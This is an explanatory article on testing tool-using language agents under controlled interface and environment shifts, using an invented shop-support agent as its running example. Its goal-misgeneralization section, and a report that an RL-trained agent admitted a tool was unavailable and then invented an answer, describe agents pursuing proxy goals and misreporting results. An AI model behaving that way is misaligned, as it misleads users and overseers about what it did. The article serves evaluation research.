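# Controlled distribution-shift tests for tool-using language agents

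## What a controlled shift test is

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or operating an interface such as a web page. Companies use them to serve customers, book travel and edit software. Developers mostly test agents in one fixed setting, but the setting can change later when an engineer renames a tool, a supplier rearranges the data its service returns, or a redesign moves a button. A controlled distribution-shift test measures how one such change affects the agent. The tester runs the agent on a task, changes one known thing about the setting, runs the agent on the same task again and compares the outcomes. The original setting is called the clean baseline, the change is called the perturbation, and the drop is the success rate in the original setting minus the success rate in the changed one.

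### How an agent works through a task

A run begins with a user's request. Along with it the model receives a list of the tools it may use, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The model responds with an action, usually a call to one tool with the arguments filled in. The software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the call and returns the result, which is the observation. It then adds both to a growing history and asks the model for its next action. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who study how trained agents cope with changed tools and feedback, write the history before step t as

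hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where q is the request, each a is an action and each o an observation. The model picks action aₜ on the basis of hₜ, and it has no other view of the database or web page it is working on. The loop ends when the agent finishes or the harness stops it. The whole sequence of actions and observations is the trajectory. Afterwards a verifier, which is an ordinary program, inspects the final state of the environment and decides whether the agent did the task.

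Suppose an invented shop-support agent has two tools. `find_order(order_id)` reads an order's record, and `cancel_order(order_id, reason)` cancels the order. This is a simplified version of the kind of shop simulated in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 users, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks, with a second language model playing the customer. Under a rule borrowed from the retail policy printed in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), the invented agent may cancel an order only while its status is "pending", and should check the status first.

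In a clean run, a customer asks the agent to cancel order W1042 and gives the reason, "no longer needed". The agent calls `find_order("W1042")`, which returns a record with the order pending and the payment processed. The agent then calls `cancel_order("W1042", "no longer needed")`, receives a confirmation and tells the customer. The verifier compares the database with the goal state, in which W1042 is cancelled for that reason and every other record is unchanged. They match, so the run counts as a success.

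If the answer key requires a particular cancellation reason, the customer's request has to include it. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) lists cancellation tasks in τ-bench whose customer script gave no reason, although the answer key required "no longer needed". An agent could fail those tasks without making a mistake, and a baseline full of such failures leaves less room for a shift to show any effect. A database check can also miss mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the shop's policy by skipping the customer's confirmation and still leave the database exactly as it should be.

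### Two meanings of "shift"

In machine learning, distribution shift means that inputs x and correct outputs y follow one probability distribution in training and another in testing. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test whether language models generalise, writes this as p(x_test, y_test) ≠ p(x_train, y_train). In the most commonly studied case, covariate shift, the inputs change while p(y|x), the rule linking input to correct output, stays the same. The closest equivalent in agent testing is a meaning-preserving shift, where the order record looks different but cancelling W1042 is still correct.

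This definition requires a known training distribution, which some studies have at least in part. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 tool-use examples and tested it on 880 others, keeping the test set's kinds of variation out of the training examples. They therefore know that the test set differs from the fine-tuning data, but not whether it differs from the data Qwen's developers used earlier. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, though its results come from a toy model. GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, which should contain no typos, so a misspelled word should be new to the model.

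Knowing the training data also helps evaluators avoid an inflated baseline. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) observes that if developers fine-tune an agent on trajectories from one environment and test it there with the same interface, the agent has already seen the tool descriptions in training.

Other work uses "shift" for any change from a clean baseline. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes its subject as a gap between tidy training and benchmark data and untidy deployment, an idea taken from robotics. It measures the difference between accuracy on 199 clean samples and accuracy on 3,522 perturbed versions of them. Its 21 models include OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI has not published, so nobody outside the company knows how many misspelled queries or timed-out calls that model met in training. The measured difference is still sound,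 but the paper can't support the explanation that it arose because the perturbed samples were unlike the model's training data. The 2022 review uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume test data differ from training data without checking, sometimes because they have no access to the training data.

The perturbed setting may be more familiar to the model than the baseline. Suppose a tester renames `find_order` to `get_order_details`, and the model has seen thousands of tools with names like the second. Success might rise, and the tester would be wrong to read that as robustness to unfamiliar names. For a commercial model, the test supports only the claim that changing one thing from a particular baseline moved the success rate by a measured amount.

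### What "controlled" requires

Suppose the tester runs 50 cancellation tasks in the clean shop and 50 different ones in a modified shop. If the agent does worse in the modified shop, the reason may be that customers there asked for harder things. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of household robots, avoids this problem by pairing each shifted run with a clean run that has the same instruction, scene, initial state, time limit and robot policy. The two runs also share a random seed, because the policy did not repeat its actions when its randomness was left uncontrolled. Pairing also reveals changes that an average hides. Under one camera shift, 8 of 80 episodes changed outcome, but the success rate stayed the same.

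*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) has the clearest paired design for tool-using agents. It holds the task, backend, initial state, injected failure, agent and model fixed and varies only the interface, meaning how the agent's available actions and their results appear to it. In one kind of case, a write to the database succeeds but the reply is lost, so an agent with a plain interface sees a timeout and cannot tell whether repeating the call would carry out the action twice. Interfaces built to handle this, for instance by making a repeated call harmless, cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points across three models. Because only the interface differed within each pair, the reduction can be attributed to it.

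The harness is easy to forget in that list. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) replaced only the serving adapter, a layer of software between the model's output and the tool calls, and kept the model's weights and the other evaluation settings fixed. On one set of simple Python function calls, the score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. A harness update between the clean and shifted runs could therefore swamp the effect of the shift.

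A controlled shift test should change only one factor. When two or more factors change, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends describing them as a bundle and not attributing the effect to any one of them. If the shop renames a tool and rearranges its output on the same day, the test measures the combined effect of both changes.

The edit must also preserve the goal. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another robotics benchmark, includes in its definition that shifts preserve the task objective and the success criterion. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions under which an edited case still tests the original task. The edit must keep the task's defining facts unchanged, be of a kind that the test's rules permit, produce a well-formed case, and leave some approved way of finishing the task. In the shop, rewriting the request to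 name a different order breaks the first condition, and removing `cancel_order` with no substitute breaks the last.

If an edit leaves the goal unchanged, the verifier should stay the same too, and it should check the result, since agents may legitimately take different routes. Shahriyar and colleagues replayed saved solutions on 16 small formal task models after renaming the route that each solution used. Every replay failed, although an exhaustive search confirmed that all 16 tasks were still valid and solvable. A tester who renames `cancel_order` to `end_order` and then looks for the old call in the log will fail every agent that adapted correctly. If the edit changes what the agent should do, for example because the order has already shipped, the verifier needs a new goal state, and the success rates before and after the edit measure different things.

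Testing on a second benchmark does not isolate the cause of a change in performance. When Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and about 35% of the airline tasks. The two domains have different databases, tools, rules and requests, and no retail task has a matching airline task. The 26-point gap is useful to someone deploying that model at an airline, but it doesn't show which of these differences made the airline tasks harder.

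### Why one change can spoil a whole run

An altered observation enters an agent's history and, as Lv and colleagues stress, conditions every later decision. An image classifier, by contrast, handles each photograph separately, so it may mislabel a blurred one, but the blur doesn't affect how it labels the next.

Here is how that could go in the shop. The tester changes the layout in which `find_order` returns its record and leaves the facts alone:

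```
clean:    {"order_id": "W1042", "order_status": "pending",
           "payment_status": "processed"}

shifted:  {"order":   {"id": "W1042", "status": "pending"},
           "payment": {"status": "processed"}}
```

The agent now mistakes the payment's status for the order's status. "Processed" is also a real order status in this shop, and processed orders cannot be cancelled, so the agent correctly applies the rule to the wrong status and tells the customer that it is too late. The customer objects that nothing has shipped. The history now contains a misread record, the agent's refusal and a complaint, none of which appeared in the clean run. The agent repeats its refusal and the run ends. W1042 is still pending, so the verifier records a failure.

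The perturbation caused the complaint, which the tester did not add, so the complaint counts as part of the perturbation's effect. This is why paired runs only need to match at the start. The final failure also doesn't show where the run went wrong. No tool returned an error, and `cancel_order` never ran.

A shift that slightly lowers an agent's accuracy on each step can greatly lower its success rate on the whole task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts from a simple model in which an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never repairs a mistake, so it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. If a shift affects every step and lowers p from 0.99 to 0.95 (illustrative numbers), the success rate over ten steps falls from about 90% to about 60%. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which reduces this effect.

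They can also do worse than the formula, because one error may lead to more. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns, with every number they needed in view, and planted wrong answers in the record of the models' earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including larger models. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This limits the finding, since such reasoning is now common, though a planted sum is a milder hazard than a tool result that the agent has misread and can't check against a second source.

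*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports more mixed results for commercial models on spatial puzzles. It compares each model's accuracy on a puzzle with and without two earlier errors in the context. The two accuracies were almost unrelated for GPT-4.1 (a rank correlation of 0.13) but fairly strongly related for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). How well accuracy without earlier errors predicts accuracy with them seems to depend on the model.

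Because the history matters, the timing of a change matters too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* separates static shifts, which the tester sets before the run and does not change, from interventions during the run. Zhou and colleagues always replace the first tool result when they inject a fault such as a timeout, so that every model encounters it at the same step. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) silently changes which tools are reliable partway through a session and compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour in a session without the change.

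### Where the method comes from

The older way to test generalisation is to keep some kinds of example out of the training set and test on those. Language researchers had long tested models on, for example, longer sentences than those in the training set. Early agent benchmarks held out larger units. In 2023, Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, reserved whole websites for testing, and ToolBench reserved tools. A held-out website differs from the training websites in many ways at once.

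Deliberately perturbing a fixed task became more common from the time of *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which derived four noisy tool environments from one clean one. Ye, Wu and colleagues focused on each model's first use of a tool because they considered longer trajectories hard to compare. *AgentRobustBench* still mostly uses single-turn tasks, with one chance to recover after a fault. *Callability Is Not Operability* follows agents through interruptions and retries and judges them by the final state of the backend.

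## Choosing what to change and what a correct agent should then do

A tester should first write down the claim the test must support, because the choice of edit depends on it. Suppose the shop's engineers plan to rename `find_order` to `get_order` next month. If the claim is that the agent will still cancel orders correctly afterwards, the test should use that exact new name and change nothing else. If the claim is that the agent reads tool descriptions and doesn't rely on familiar names, `get_order` is a poor choice because it still suggests what the tool does. Lv and colleagues used random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`, which leave the description as the only clue, so an agent that copes with `get_order` could still fail with `Tool_2A3D`.

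A claim about deployment also needs evidence that the change happens in deployment. Zhou and colleagues tied each of their 22 edits to a GitHub bug report or a peer-reviewed study, and they fetched every cited report again to check its content. In one report, OpenAI's agent software hung after two servers registered tools under the same name. In the matching test, the model sees two tools with the same name and has to call the right one. The bug report is good evidence that duplicate names occur in real systems, but it doesn't show how often models choose the wrong tool, because the software failed in that incident, not the model.

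### Four published classifications

Lists of categories help a tester notice factors they would otherwise overlook. Lv and colleagues base their categories on the agent's loop. Query shifts alter the request, action shifts alter the tools, and observation shifts alter what the tools return. A domain shift alters all three but keeps the underlying chain of steps, as when an address search becomes a medical registration.

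Zhou and colleagues take their categories from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its environment. Observation edits misspell or reword the request and paraphrase the descriptions of tools and parameters. Action edits add easily confused tools, and transition edits make the first tool call fail. Reward edits insert text about a tool's cost or speed, and sometimes add a line to the request asking for a cheap or quick option. The name "reward" is misleading because in the mathematical model it means the score for an action.

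*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) follows a single tool call from start to finish. It changes the tool interface (names and descriptions), the user's intent as expressed in the request, the tool's output, or the runtime environment (timeouts and other execution failures).

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on synthetic tasks that used 373 tools. They used five factors to describe how nine outside benchmarks differed from that training: task distribution, tool pool, toolset, protocol and environment.

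The table places some edits to the shop in each scheme, going by the definitions in the four papers.

| Edit to the shop | Lv and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the customer's request | query | observation | user intent | task distribution |
| Rename `find_order` | action | reward, and only alongside other edits | tool interface | no clear place |
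| Offer an extra, similar tool | action | action | no clear place | toolset, or tool pool if the tool is new to the agent |
| Return the order record in a new layout | observation | no clear place | tool output | no clear place |
| Make the first call time out | observation | transition | runtime environment | no clear place |
| Change the format of a tool call | action | no clear place | no clear place | protocol |
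| Let calls make lasting changes to the data | no clear place | no clear place | no clear place | environment |
| Turn the shop into a clinic | domain | no clear place | no clear place | task distribution, tool pool and toolset |

"Observation" is the most confusing term. Lv and colleagues use it for returned results, and Zheng and colleagues call their tool-output category "tool-output/observation". In Zhou and colleagues' formal model, observations include the outputs of earlier tool calls, but their four observation edits change only the request and the tool text. They report that these edits reduced performance by less than 5 percentage points for each of their 21 models. Zheng and colleagues report that tool-output/observation edits reduced success the most, to an average of 45.5% from 97.9% in clean runs. These findings are compatible because the first concerns paraphrases and typos,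 while the second concerns damaged results.

The "reward" category has a similar problem. In one variant, Zhou and colleagues shorten the correct tool's name from `mutation_type.find` to `mut_type.find` and give the old name to a wrong tool. A model that picks the wrong tool may have followed the familiar name or the misleading text about cost. A tester can avoid both confusions by naming what was edited, for example "reworded request" or "missing field in the order record", and using the category name only in the index.

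### DIVE's five factors

Chen and colleagues define each factor relative to their own synthetic training data. A task-distribution shift means the user's instructions come from outside those synthetic tasks. The tool pool is every tool a benchmark uses, and the toolset is the selection available in one task. If a shop agent had trained with `find_order` and `cancel_order` in some tasks and `find_order` and a refund tool in others, a task offering all three would change the toolset but not the pool. A parcel-tracking tool absent from training would change the pool. Protocol is how the agent invokes tools, such as through structured function calls or plain web requests. An environment shift introduces a backend that preserves changes from one call to the next, such as a patient database or a software container.

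A new combination of tools does not always count as a shift. Chen and colleagues give every task in their in-distribution test a new random selection of 15 to 50 tools, but they drew the training selections in the same way, so the agent has had practice with unfamiliar selections of this kind. By contrast, a benchmark that offers only web search and page browsing counts as a toolset shift, even though the agent trained with similar tools.

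None of the nine benchmarks isolates a single factor. Those that change the fewest factors still change both the task distribution and the toolset. MedAgentBench, a simulated medical-records system, changes all five factors, while Toolathlon, which has 604 tools across 32 applications, changes all but the protocol. The number of changed factors also predicts difficulty poorly, since the trained model solved 57.3% of MedAgentBench but 8.3% of Toolathlon. Toolathlon is hard for much larger models too. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of those compared, solved 36.4%. Isolating the effect of protocol would require running the same medical tasks once with web requests and once with function calls.

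Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating a factor on the training side. Starting from finance tasks, they increased the training set from 12,000 to 48,000 examples in two ways. One added new selections of the finance tools, and the other added about as many new selections but also brought in tools from other domains. Both improved results on the outside benchmarks, but the gains from new selections alone levelled off sooner. This is a reason to distinguish the tool pool from the toolset when planning a test. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of new tools, because each new domain also brought tasks on new subjects.

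### Three kinds of correct response

After choosing an edit, the tester has to decide what a correct agent would do in the edited setting. The agent may need to act as before, act differently, or stop and tell the user why.

Some changes should not affect what the agent does. If the tester renames `cancel_order` to `end_order` and keeps its description, the agent should make the same call under the new name. The goal state doesn't change, so any drop in the agent's score measures the harm from the rename.

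Some changes require a correct agent to act differently. Lv and colleagues kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid its use. In the shop, a tester could edit the description of `cancel_order` to mark the tool as retired and require agents to use `void_order` instead. Both tools might leave the database in the same state, so the verifier also has to check that the agent never called the retired one. Lv and colleagues also changed a tool to multiply a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5, without changing its interface. The shop's equivalent is a new policy under which agents must record "changed mind" where they used to record "no longer needed", and the goal state has to be updated to match.

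**Stop and say so.** Lv and colleagues made tasks unsolvable either by removing necessary information from the request, with a human check, or by making a necessary tool return a fatal error when no other tool could do the job. The shop agent can usually ask for a missing order number, so the task is unsolvable only if the simulated customer can't supply it and the agent has no other way to look up the order. If `cancel_order` has permanently failed, the agent should tell the customer that order W1042 is still active.

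A single database check cannot score that last case properly. The tester might keep the original goal state, in which W1042 is cancelled, or replace it with one in which nothing has changed:

| What the agent does after `cancel_order` fails for good | Original goal: order cancelled | New goal: database unchanged | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer that the order is still active | fail | pass | yes |
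| Tells the customer that the order is cancelled | fail | pass | no |
| Repeats the call until the harness stops the run | fail | pass | no |

The honest agent differs from the other two in what it told the customer, which neither goal state captures, so the verifier also needs to check the final message. Including unsolvable tasks in an ordinary success rate creates another error. For example, if 20 of 100 shifted tasks are unsolvable and the tester keeps the original goal, a perfect agent scores 80% and appears to have dropped 20 points.

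Lv and colleagues score these cases separately, with a refusal rate:

refusal rate = unsolvable tasks that the agent correctly identifies ÷ all unsolvable tasks

An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate, so that rate means little without the success rate on solvable tasks. Zheng and colleagues require a more detailed response to runtime faults. The model must report the status of the call, whether a retry makes sense, the type of failure and the result to keep. A run succeeds only if every applicable report matches the answer key.

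Answer keys can differ on the right response to the same fault. Zhou and colleagues give full credit to a model that retries with the correct tool and none to a model that gives up, even after a message that its credentials are "invalid or expired". Zheng and colleagues treat a denied permission as something that a retry usually won't fix. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, one 3-billion-parameter model failed 808 runs with injected errors. In 47% of those, it made no second call and often reported only that the tool seemed to have failed. Stopping was probably premature after a timeout and reasonable after a rejected credential. The 808 failures cover six kinds of error, so the 47% doesn't show how often the model was right to stop.

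Requests with missing information raise the same difficulty. Zheng and colleagues make some requests vague but always leave a way to recover the intended call, so the correct action stays the same. Lv and colleagues remove the information altogether, so the correct response is to refuse. An agent that declines every vague request would do badly on the first benchmark and well on the second.

An edit can also unintentionally change which kind of response is correct. Zheng and colleagues deleted evidence from tool results and had a human annotator review what remained. For the most heavily edited results, the annotator could recover the original answer at least partly in only 7 of 20 cases. The answer key still required the original answer, so in some of the other 13 cases, an agent that reported the missing evidence may have given the better response and still failed. The tester should decide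 on the correct response before running any model, and a person should confirm that the agent has enough information to give it.

### Shifts that reveal what an agent learned to pursue

Some tests concern the goal an agent learned in training. In 2022, two groups, led by Langosco and by Shah, introduced the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong goal. This can happen when a proxy goal leads to nearly the same behaviour as the true goal during training but to different behaviour later.

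*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, which is almost always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

Their formal definition starts by sorting levels, which are individual settings such as one maze layout. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is then a change in how often the distinguishing levels occur:

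- in training, a level is C-distinguishing with probability α;
- in deployment, a level is C-distinguishing with probability β, where 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1;
- all other levels are non-distinguishing.

The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1, so the two goals rarely conflict in training but usually do at test.

Ordinary training can miss the problem because it stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal, within some margin ε of the best. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average in training. When α ≤ ε, this policy falls within the margin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can then lose more than βC in deployment. With illustrative values of α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, it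 loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on what the network tends to learn.

In their experiments with standard training on randomly generated mazes, the mouse kept favouring the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2%, the smallest nonzero proportion they tried, was enough in a modified version of the video game CoinRun. The threshold evidently depends on the task, so a tester can't assume that a few counterexamples in training have stopped the agent from learning the proxy goal.

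A low score on the new levels doesn't by itself show goal misgeneralization, because a mouse that can't navigate also scores badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also measured true reward when the goals agreed and proxy reward when they disagreed. Both were high, so the agents could still navigate. In one comparison, they changed the correct route by moving only the cheese, across 122 positions, while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Some of their test mazes had no solution, so they used the score of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels as the realistic ceiling.

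These agents learned in small grid worlds with a known α. A version for the shop agent could begin with training on cancellation requests in which 99 of every 100 orders are pending (illustrative numbers). In those 99 cases, "cancel when the policy allows it" and "cancel whatever the customer asks" lead to the same action. The tester then changes only W1042's status, to "processed". If the agent reads the status correctly but still cancels, with the right order number and reason, its behaviour fits the second rule, the proxy. If it sends a malformed call, it has failed through lack of skill.

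If `cancel_order` rejects processed orders, the database ends up unchanged whichever goal the agent follows, so the tester must let the call go through or log the attempt. If the model's training data are secret, α is unknown, and the tester can report only that the agent broke the rule.

Lv and colleagues' unsolvable tasks have much the same structure, although they don't describe them in these terms. The training rewards were based on the assumption that every task had an answer, so "answer when the tools allow it" and "always answer" led to the same behaviour. After a fatal error, the agent trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, but they did not test the explanation directly by retraining that agent with a reward for refusing.

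## Changing tool names, descriptions and call formats

A tester can change the text that describes a tool without touching the code behind it, which makes this kind of shift easy to control. Along with each request, the shop agent receives an entry like this one for `cancel_order`:

```
name:         cancel_order
description:  Cancels one order. The order must be pending.
arguments:    order_id   the number of the order
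              reason     why the customer is cancelling
```

The edits below change that entry, the list it belongs to, or the way the agent writes a call. The agent should still cancel W1042 for the reason the customer gave.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `cancel_order` | `end_order` |
| Meaningless symbol | `cancel_order` | `z2`, with the same description |
| Paraphrased description | "Cancels one order. The order must be pending." | "Use this to call off a single order that is still pending." |
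| Renamed parameter | `cancel_order(order_id, reason)` | `cancel_order(order_number, reason)` |
| Changed call format | `{"name": "cancel_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "reason": "no longer needed"}}` | `Action: cancel_order`, then on a new line `Action Input: {"order_id": "W1042", "reason": "no longer needed"}` |
| Added distractor | `find_order`, `cancel_order` | the same two, plus `hold_order(order_id, reason)`: "Pauses one pending order." |
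| Duplicate name | one tool called `cancel_order` | a further `cancel_order(subscription_id, reason)`: "Stops a repeat delivery." |

### How to make each edit

A tester can rename a tool by putting a small translator between the agent and the shop. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* uses one in its test method, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). The translator replaces old names with new ones in the instructions and in later observations. When the agent calls `z2`, the translator passes `cancel_order` to the shop, so the database check works as before. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) scores the agent's calls directly, so after renaming parameters it rewrites each expected call to match.

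The tester also has to decide what happens when the agent uses an old name. PIPE rejects the call, and in the failed runs printed in the paper, the error message includes the new name. A real service might keep accepting the old name for a year, or return an error without the new name. This choice affects the size of the performance drop, so it belongs in the description of the test.

A synonym should mean the same thing as the original word. Several reviewers independently checked each of PIPE's pairs, but the list still includes `unseal` for `open` and `warm` for `heat`, which could confuse an agent that had never seen the originals. `end_order` is also flawed because it could mean completing an order. Testing two or three synonyms helps show whether a drop in performance comes from renaming in general or from one awkward word.

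When a tool's name is replaced with a meaningless symbol, its description has to say what the tool does. "Cancels one order" is enough. If the description had been only "The order must be pending", the edit would have removed information that the agent needs. It's also best to rename every tool at once, because an agent that sees `find_order` next to `z2` can guess what `z2` does by elimination. Automatic replacement needs checking too. In TextCraft, a crafting game that PIPE includes, changing the action `craft` to `z3` also replaced the ordinary verb, so the instructions offer recipes "to z3 items".

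A paraphrased description must keep every limit in the original (here, that the order is pending) and shouldn't add praise for the tool. When renaming a parameter, the tester should update any example in the description that uses the old name, unless the test is about outdated documentation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat outdated examples as a separate edit.

The format edit in the table replaces a structured function call with labelled plain text. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) includes prompts for both formats. The names, descriptions and arguments stay the same, but the harness needs a new parser, and parser errors can be mistaken for agent errors. Wang and Sang's adapter swap is a cautionary example. Before running a model, the tester should check the parser on some correct calls written by hand. Moving the agent to a command line would be a larger change,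 since it also changes how the agent receives results.

A distractor should look relevant but be unable to complete the task. For example, `hold_order` leaves the order open, so an agent that picks it will fail the database check. Tools with the same name need to differ in some other way that the harness can use to route the call, such as the arguments in the table. If the arguments also matched, no call could specify the right tool, and the harness would be at fault for the failure.

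### Old names and fine-tuned agents

Many developers improve agents by trajectory-SFT, fine-tuning a model on recorded runs of a stronger one. The model may learn what each tool does, or it may learn to reproduce strings such as `click[...]` that recur in the recordings. If the test uses the same names as the training data, the model's score will be the same either way. To separate these possibilities, PIPE compares scores when actions have their original names, synonyms or symbols, while keeping the tasks and what the actions do fixed. It uses 16 environments from two collections of simulated tasks, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym.

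Performance fell most on AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent's reward depends on how well the product it chooses fits the request. The synonym edit changed `search` and `click` to `query` and `select`, and the symbol edit changed them to `z1` and `z2`.

| Model | Fine-tuned on AgentBench runs? | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | yes | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
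| AgentLM-14B | yes | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70B | yes | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | no | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

With synonyms, the fine-tuned models lost most or nearly all of their score, while the GPT models lost little or gained. GPT-3.5's gain may be due to chance, since the paper reports only one score per condition and no confidence interval. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training on AgentBench, because the AgentLM models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and differ from the GPT models in many other ways. Scores for Llama 2 before fine-tuning would have been a more useful baseline.

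The AgentGym half of the study has that control. It tests two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both open model families, before and after fine-tuning. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51 with the original action names, but lowered it from 47 to 36.5 when synonyms replaced those names and from 52 to 37.5 when symbols did. This is the best evidence in the paper that fine-tuning can teach a model to depend on names.

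In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the results were more mixed. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60.08 to 86.16 with the original names and from 55.28 to 67.11 with synonyms. The gain was smaller with synonyms but did not disappear, so the model had learned something about the tasks as well as the original names.

Counts of calls to old names give more direct evidence. In SciWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B made 13 to 14 such calls per task, compared with 0.15 or fewer before fine-tuning. In one printed run from WebShop, an agent tried `click`, received an error with instructions to use `press`, and tried `click` again.

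The damage varied a lot between environments. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* suggests that models learn what tools do when they have few tools and many examples of each, and rely on memorised strings when they have many tools and few examples. SciWorld, with 26 actions, fits this explanation. AgentBench's WebShop and database environments don't fit so well. Each has only two actions, and their numbers of examples are not very different (351 and 538), yet AgentLM-14B collapsed in WebShop and held steady at about 38 in the database tasks. The 70B version fell from 42 to 2 in the database tasks with synonyms.

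The edits also differ between environments. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, PIPE changed the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`, which the agent writes before its reasoning and its move, to `THINK` and `MOVE`, and then to `z1` and `z2`. It didn't rename any household actions. In the word game Wordle, it changed `Action:` to `Guess:`. These are edits to the call format, so an average over all 16 environments mixes call-format changes with renamed actions.

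More training sometimes reduced the model's dependence on the original names. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the data and tested it after each. On the database tasks, the score with original names rose early while the scores with new names fell, but the gap later narrowed. In SciWorld, the gap stayed wide throughout. A developer who decided when to stop training by looking only at the score with original names could end up with a version that handles new names worse.

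### A collapse without fine-tuning

The shortcut explanation does not easily account for GPT-5-mini's results. The model was not fine-tuned on these runs, yet its WebShop score under symbols fell as low as those of the models that were. It may have encountered WebShop in OpenAI's own training, but a model that could only produce `click` should also have failed when the synonym test changed the action to `select`, and GPT-5-mini scored 34.2 on that test.

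The names may have supplied information that the descriptions left out, or the model may have been unable to produce a valid call in the new form. The published scores don't show which. To investigate, a tester could write fuller descriptions for `z1` and `z2` and run the task again. If the score recovered, the original drop would be better explained by the incomplete descriptions than by reliance on memorised names.

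On AgentGym's version of WebShop, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 21.9 with the original names to 6.68 with synonyms and 7.29 with symbols. The paper reports 0.00 calls to old names for this model, so a large drop after renaming doesn't prove that an agent memorised them. The shortcut explanation is still plausible for the AgentLM models, but the paper counts old-name calls only for AgentGym, so readers can't check that explanation against the largest drops in the table above.

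The opposite problem is that some habits predate trajectory-SFT. In an environment where the agent writes database queries, PIPE replaced the `sql` label that marks a block of code. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, still used the old label about once per task, presumably because it had seen that label so often in ordinary code.

### Interface Reliance

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* also measures which name an agent prefers when both work. Each action gets its original name and a synonym, and the researchers count calls under each. For K tasks, with n_old and n_new as the two counts in a task, Interface Reliance is

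IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log[ (n_old + α) / (n_new + α) ] )

where the sum runs over the tasks. The constant α, set to 1 in the main results, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher value means the agent leans towards the old names.

The formula takes a geometric mean of the ratios, which limits how much one long task can affect the result. Suppose an agent makes one call in one task, under the new name, and 20 calls in another, all under old names. The ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost all of it from the long task, while their geometric mean is about 3.2.

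Agents may also favour whichever name comes first in the prompt. To counterbalance this, the researchers ran every task twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first. The paper gives two accounts of how they combined the runs. The main text averages the call counts and then applies the formula, while an appendix computes a score for each order and averages the logarithms. These methods can give different scores. For a hypothetical agent that made only nine old-name calls in one order and only one new-name call in the other, the first method would give 3.7 and the second 2.2. Anyone using the metric should choose one method and report which.

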